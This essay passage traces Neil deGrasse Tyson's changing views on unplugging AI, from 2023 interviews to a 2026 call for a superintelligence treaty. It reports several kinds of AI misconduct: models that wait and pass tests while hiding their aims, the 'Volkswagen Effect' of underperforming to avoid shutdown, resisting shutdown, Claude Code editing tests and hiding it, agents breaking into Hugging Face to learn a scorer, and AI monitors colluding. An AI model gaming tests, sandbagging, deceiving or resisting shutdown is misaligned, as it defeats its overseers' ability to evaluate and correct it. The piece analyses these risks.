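The operators can then learn very little from good behaviour. Suppose they consider a system equally likely to be safe or dangerous, a safe one always passes their test, and a dangerous one clever enough to wait passes 99 per cent of the time. After a pass, the probability that the system is dangerous falls from 50 per cent to 0.99 / 1.99, or about 49.7 per cent. The long track record that the SelfAwarePatterns blogger wanted would be good evidence only about a machine that cannot plan around the test.

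There are two decent replies. First, an AI needs skill to hide its aims while it waits, so less capable systems should give themselves away before any system can hide its aims perfectly, and people can learn from those failures. Second, waiting is risky for the AI. Developers replace their models often, so a system that expects them to retire it next year may have to act while its chances are still poor, and a failed attempt would give people a valuable warning.

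People would still have to catch the AI quickly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents under evaluation took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. OpenAI realised what had happened only afterwards. The agents were not hiding a plan to survive, so the incident is more evidence about how well people supervise large numbers of agents than about whether an AI would hide its intentions and wait.

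### Reaching the switch and using it

A trained AI model is a set of files, and anyone who has the files and enough suitable computers can run it. Companies already run many copies of a popular model in different places, so switching it off means stopping every copy rather than unplugging one machine. If somebody has stolen the files, or the system has copied itself elsewhere, the developer may not know where to look.

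At present, people can switch off the largest models by powering down the data centres that run them. These are big buildings full of specialised chips that draw enormous amounts of electricity, and they have owners, staff and grid connections. A runaway copy of one of today's largest models could not hide on somebody's laptop. In his exchange with Russell, LeCun argued that a superintelligent machine's size and needs leave it open to physical attack, just as a virus can kill a person without being clever.

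This protection will probably weaken. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it, and engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of fewer chips. Each improvement means a copy could run in more places. A data centre's owner also may not know what customers are using its machines for.

Someone must also decide to use the switch. Hospitals, banks and power grids could come to depend on AI for work that their staff no longer know how to do, and shutting it down might then kill people. The person in charge would face a choice like the robot's in the off-switch game. Suppose that a shutdown is certain to do 100 units of harm, and that there is a 1 per cent chance that the AI will otherwise do 5,000 units. The expected harm from leaving it on is only 50 units, so a conscientious operator leaves it on. If the possible harm is human extinction, leaving it on has the greater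 expected harm, but an operator will conclude this only if they take that possibility seriously. The AI might be supplying much of the evidence for that judgement, and it might also be good at persuading people.

This kind of dependence is partly a choice. Turning off an advanced AI does not mean turning off every computer, and a hospital could fall back on older software or manual procedures if it had kept them working. Regulators could require such fallbacks and make operators practise using them. Without that preparation, a hospital could not quickly return to older methods.

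Competition makes the decision harder, because a company that shuts down its best system loses customers to rivals that keep theirs running. The shutdown also may not reduce the danger much if the rivals' systems are just as risky. Russell said that people could not switch off Facebook's software because it operated inside a corporation designed to maximise profit. He meant that the obstacle was commercial, since the engineers could have cut the power. A government can overcome that obstacle within its own borders by ordering every company to stop at once, and large data centres are hard to conceal from inspectors. It cannot order companies in other countries to stop, so shutting down their systems would require those countries' governments to agree.

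## What Tyson has said since ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

In March 2026 Tyson called for a treaty under which nobody builds superintelligence. Three years earlier he had thought that trying to ban progress in AI was futile. OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes fluently on almost any subject, in November 2022. By the following spring interviewers were asking Tyson about AI again, and he was cheerful about it.

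### Compartments, fakes and adaptation

Tyson gave the advice closest to his old position in a VladTV interview from about April 2023. Discussing *The Mandalorian*, a *Star Wars* series with dangerous robots, he said people should "compartmentalize" AI and give it only a handful of tasks, just as "you don't give the coffee maker control over your car". He also wanted people to "double our understanding and implementation of firewalls". The date is inferred from *So you compartmentalize it*, an undated We Got This Covered article that mentions the series finale "earlier this month".

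Tyson was now proposing confinement rather than an off switch, though in 2018 he had said that an AI gets out of its box every time. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, because in 2018 he was imagining a mind far smarter than its keeper. A coffee maker can't persuade anyone to let it out and doesn't need access to a car, so keeping such machines separate is ordinary good engineering. This is harder to do with a language model, because people like having one system for their letters, programs and travel plans, and it becomes more useful with every account they connect to it.

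In May 2023 Tyson told a Fox podcast that the "immediate threat" from AI was its ability to fake things, such as a person's voice. Part of him wondered whether the fakes would become so good that nobody trusted the internet any more and "we just have to simply shut it down", Fox News reported. He meant that people would give up the internet because it had become worthless to them, and he thought this might even be AI's greatest gift. He was not proposing a shutdown as a way to stop a dangerous AI.

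Two months earlier, Musk and more than a thousand others had signed an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tyson called this "completely unrealistic" and said the signatories should have asked for more effort to foresee and prevent the bad things AI could do. At about the same time, he told Fox News that one could "futilely try to ban the progress of AI" or develop tools to tame it.

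Mostly, though, he argued that people would adapt. In June he told the science and religion podcast Hunger for Wholeness, in the episode *Star-struck and AI Futures with Neil deGrasse Tyson (Part 1)*, that computers had long been guiding missiles, planning routes and winning at chess. He said people were alarmed now only because a computer could write their term papers, so there was "no extra reason to freak out". He described AI as a machine that replaced brain power, as earlier machines had replaced muscle. He was also fine with a true AI having thoughts of its own: "Let it think". The unplug argument starts from the premise that AI is a tool with no wishes. Here Tyson was willing to drop that premise and stayed calm without mentioning an off switch, but he did not ask what such an AI might think of doing.

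The history of adaptation is good evidence about machines that do one job. A chess program's task doesn't extend beyond the board, and people who lose to it can work out what to do next. But people can adapt to a technology only if they survive its worst failure, and whether they would survive a superintelligence's worst failure is in dispute.

In about early June, Tyson gave a keynote at the technology conference Rev 4. He accepted that AI needed some checks and balances, but dismissed the idea of mechanised overlords. When heads of AI and captains of industry say that people should fear it, he said, "we presume they understand what they're talking about". InformationWeek's *DOS Won't Hunt* objected that Tyson assumed too much, because part of his case depended on the public eventually rejecting misinformation. The objection also applies to his idea about the internet, since people who believe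 the fakes have no reason to leave. The unplug argument has the same weakness, because it relies on people noticing the trouble and acting on it.

Tyson does not say in any of these 2023 reports that he could unplug a dangerous AI. He was roughly as relaxed about AI as he had been in 2015, but for different reasons.

### Guests who talked about the switch

Tyson later heard the main objections to the unplug argument from people who had worked on AI for decades. Steve Omohundro, who wrote about a chess-playing robot that resists its owner, appeared in the StarTalk episode *The Ethics of AI with Batya Friedman & Steve Omohundro*, probably recorded around the start of 2025. He told Tyson that an AI with even a simple goal will try to get more resources, copy itself, and keep people from turning it off. He expected systems capable of doing this within a year or two.

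Omohundro wanted to keep AI as a tool with no agency, meaning no power to pursue its own aims. Tyson liked this idea. He said astrophysicists already leave much of their work to software they have trained, which frees them for a day at the seaside, and he was happy with that arrangement. But Omohundro thought rules alone would not keep AI that way, because people had already downloaded freely available models hundreds of millions of times. He wanted limits built into the hardware, with mathematical proofs that no AI could get round them. AI would have to help design that hardware, which somebody in the studio compared to asking a prisoner to design the cell. Omohundro agreed that nobody should give the job to an agent, which might hide a back door in the design. The proof is supposed to prevent this, since people can check it without trusting whoever wrote it, but it can guarantee only the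 properties that somebody thought to specify.

Hinton was a guest on StarTalk in late February 2026, less than three weeks before the museum debate. The show's *The Origins of Artificial Intelligence with Geoffrey Hinton* summarises what he called the "Volkswagen Effect", in which a model deliberately performs badly so that people will not unplug it. The name refers to the diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. If a model can also recognise a test and change its behaviour, its operators may underestimate it until they can no longer switch it off safely.

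### The museum debate of March 2026

On 17 March 2026 Tyson chaired another Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate about AI, eight years after he withdrew the unplug argument at an earlier one. The American Museum of Natural History's *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2026) lists six panelists. Three argued about control: Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, where Yudkowsky works; Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; and Cynthia Rush, a statistician at Columbia University. At the start, Tyson told the audience that he was part of a class action against the AI company Anthropic, which he said had used about nine of his books without permission.

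Soares had recently co-written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which "it" is superintelligence. He said that for years people had assured him nobody would be "dumb enough to put this AI on the Internet". When he explained how things could still go wrong, they told him nobody would train AIs to run autonomously. He thinks much of the danger comes from people who "rush to do the craziest stuff". This speech appears under Schmidt's name in the American Museum of Natural History's transcript, but the speaker is clearly Soares, because Schmidt goes on to object to its assumptions.

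In 2018, Tyson pictured an AI that would have to persuade a gatekeeper to let it out. But developers connected their systems to the internet because customers wanted them to, so no AI had to persuade anyone. This weakens the case for confinement in a way he had not considered.

Soares also said that the unwanted behaviour was no longer theoretical. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, will sometimes edit the tests its program is supposed to pass. If the user complains, it acknowledges that the user did not want this, but it may then do it again and hide it better. Schmidt answered that such systems predict the next word and do not choose their own objectives, so the user should tell them each step to take. "And then it'll follow them", he said. "Sometimes", said Soares. Schmidt's advice probably helps, since clearer instructions also ended the resistance to shutdown in Google DeepMind's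 experiments, but users can rule out only the shortcuts they have thought of.

Schmidt did see a danger point, when systems begin to improve themselves, and he expected serious regulation by then. He believed there was "plenty of evidence" that people could contain and steer a superintelligence, but did not describe it. The mechanism he had in mind was "AI that controls AI", and Tyson asked what could go wrong.

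Unlike a human gatekeeper, an AI guard doesn't get tired and can read as fast as the system it watches. But if the guard is much less capable than that system, the system may fool it as it would fool a person. If the guard is equally capable, people need some reason to trust it, which is the same problem they had with the original system. The two might also cooperate. Four months after the debate, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in a break-in together, although none of them was guarding the others.

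Schmidt conceded that developers cannot test for abilities that appear unexpectedly. He said they release a model, find the problems and fix them fast. Soares thought that was fine as long as the models were less clever than people. He compared AI companies to the builders of a nuclear power station who have two expert safety teams, one trying to find out what is happening inside and the other measuring "whether it's currently exploding".

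Rush was calmer for another reason. She said a language model is a mathematical equation, though writing it out would take a stack of paper a mile high, and she saw no mind or goals in it. Another speaker replied that a house cat is just biochemistry and cannot kill you, "but that doesn't mean that tigers are fake". The transcript attributes the reply to Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, but it more likely came from Soares, since Callison-Burch had called a murderous AI "speculative fiction" a little earlier.

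The cat is a fair answer to the point about mathematics, because understanding the mathematics doesn't let anyone predict how the whole system will behave. Rush also made a better argument, that a bigger model will not start to pursue long-term goals by itself and that engineers would have to add memory and the means to act. She may be right, but companies are already selling agents with those additions. Latanya Sweeney, who teaches technology and government at Harvard, said on the same stage that she looked forward to agents that would negotiate purchases for her.

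Tyson doubted whether an AI that learns from human work could do anything truly new. Someone, again probably Soares, answered with an example from astronomy. Tycho Brahe recorded Mars's position each night by looking at the sky. A system that has to predict the next entry in his journal cannot look at the sky, so it does best by discovering the laws of planetary motion. Brahe never found those laws, but Johannes Kepler did, using Brahe's records. Learning to predict what people wrote can therefore require knowledge that the writers lacked.

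Nobody on the panel proposed unplugging a superintelligence. The only AI that anyone mentioned turning off was the personal assistant that Schmidt imagined everyone would have by 2030, which "you can turn off if you don't like it".

### The treaty

Tyson began his closing speech by describing how people adapt to AI. He had seen computers win at chess and Siri arrive on the iPhone, and people had grown so used to each advance that they no longer thought of it as AI. He expected much more of that by 2030. Then he made an exception for AI "that transcends all of our intelligence" and said, "I have to agree with Nate." He said other AI work should continue because it could lead to new medicines, among other things, "but that branch of AI is lethal". He said no one should build it and everyone should agree to that by treaty.

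The museum's transcript gives his next sentence as "Treaties are not perfect, but the best we have is humans." TechRadar's *That branch of AI is lethal* quotes the second half as "they're the best we have as humans", which makes more sense and is probably what he said.

He did not mention that he had changed his mind about bans since 2023. The new proposal is narrower than the one he had called unrealistic, because it would stop only superintelligence, while the open letter would have paused every system above a certain power. A treaty would also remove the need to rely on the safeguards he had trusted before, the switch and the box, which are both for a machine that already exists.

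Tyson based his view that countries would sign on the Cold War. He said each side negotiated once it understood that a nuclear attack would bring retaliation and "everybody dies", which is known as mutual assured destruction (MAD). He said people will negotiate again as the dangers of superintelligence become "more and more real".

Cold War history gives this some support. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first test ban in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. But mutually assured destruction discouraged them from using weapons that both had built, and they went on building more. A treaty that keeps countries from acquiring a weapon at all would be a closer precedent for Tyson's.

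The nuclear danger was also easier to see. Everyone knew what had happened to Hiroshima, and each government could count the other's missiles. A superintelligence that behaved well until it was ready might provide no such demonstration, or only one. Tyson's forecast depends on the danger becoming visible in time to negotiate. TechRadar similarly wrote that acting too early could stifle progress and acting too late "could make control impossible". Sweeney had said at the debate that technology moves in months and policy in years, and the first nuclear test ban came 18 years after the first bomb.

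Neither superpower could expect to win a nuclear war, but a government might well expect to win a race to superintelligence. Suppose a government values winning at 100 and counts its own destruction as a loss of 1,000. If it thinks a superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of destroying everyone, building one is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120, and it should welcome a treaty. If it puts the chance at 5 per cent, building one is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45, and it keeps building. So governments that agree about the stakes may still disagree about signing a treaty. Even a government that thinks the risk is high may keep building if it expects its rivals to build a superintelligence whatever it does.

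Tyson knew of this difficulty. In the StarTalk conversation after Omohundro's interview, someone, probably Tyson, said that mutually assured destruction led the superpowers to negotiate because "they realized they couldn't win", not because they thought the weapons were bad. Tyson himself, citing a book he had co-written, argued there that the superpowers gave up nuclear tests around the time computers could calculate the results. His history is shaky, since the 1963 treaty allowed underground tests and both countries continued them for decades. Still, either explanation suggests that countries most readily give up what they can do without. One speaker in that conversation thought it unlikely that all nations would ever follow the same rules. If that was Tyson too, he had become much more hopeful by March 2026.

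A further objection is that AI is software, which, as TechRadar noted, "has a way of slipping across borders". Unlike a missile, which needs a silo, a file can be in another country within minutes. This matters a great deal once somebody has built a superintelligence, which is a strong reason for not waiting until then. It matters less for a treaty against building one, because inspectors could find construction on the scale of current AI infrastructure. Kate Crawford, who studies the physical side of AI at the University of Southern California, told the audience that the big technology companies were spending 700 billion dollars a year on that infrastructure, or about 20 Manhattan Projects.

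Soares claimed that a halt would be "easier than nuclear arms control". He said the world would have to give up only the race to build ever smarter systems that nobody understands, not self-driving cars, AI for drug discovery or even autonomous weapons. He did not argue the comparison in detail. A halt would be easier in that no country would have to dismantle an arsenal, and the specialised chips are expensive and hard to make. But warheads have no civilian use, whereas the chips and much of the research behind superintelligence also serve the AI that Soares and Tyson want to keep. The treaty would have to define where the forbidden branch of AI begins, and companies would have a strong incentive to work right up to that limit. As methods improve, a dangerous system may also need fewer chips, so inspectors would have to find smaller sites. Soares is probably right about the next few years,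 but his claim becomes weaker the longer the treaty has to last.

### August to November 2026

Tyson's later remarks are recorded mostly in other people's summaries. At the end of August he appeared on a Fox panel show, where the guests speculated about whether technology can surpass human intelligence. Addvensky's *Neil deGrasse Tyson* (2026) has the headline "Get AI To Solve Its Own Problem" but does not quote him. If the headline is accurate, he had moved closer to Schmidt's idea of AI that controls AI, which he had mocked in March. He may equally have been joking, since the segment was partly a game.

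On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that an alignment researcher still at Anthropic then put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. On 17 September the celebrity news site TMZ stopped Tyson in New York to ask about such warnings.

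TMZ's *Neil deGrasse Tyson Says Not All A.I. Is Bad* (2026) begins by reporting that he thinks "we shouldn't pull the plug on A.I." The wording is TMZ's and refers to abandoning AI altogether. The article quotes Tyson only in fragments. He acknowledged the "risk of taking us all over", wanted guardrails at the "edge" of AI, and called on company heads and world leaders to prevent a "mutual assured destruction scenario". In March he had used that phrase for the fear that made rivals negotiate, but here it seems to mean the catastrophe itself. At the museum, he had made the same distinction between a dangerous edge of AI and the useful rest.

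He was on Fox again in November, mainly to discuss a fast-moving object that orbits the Sun and how a first meeting with aliens might go. According to the summary in Fox News Radio's *We're All Going to Die* (2026), he called global guardrails on AI essential. Guardrails could mean the treaty he had asked for in March or something much weaker, and neither TMZ nor Fox reported which he meant.
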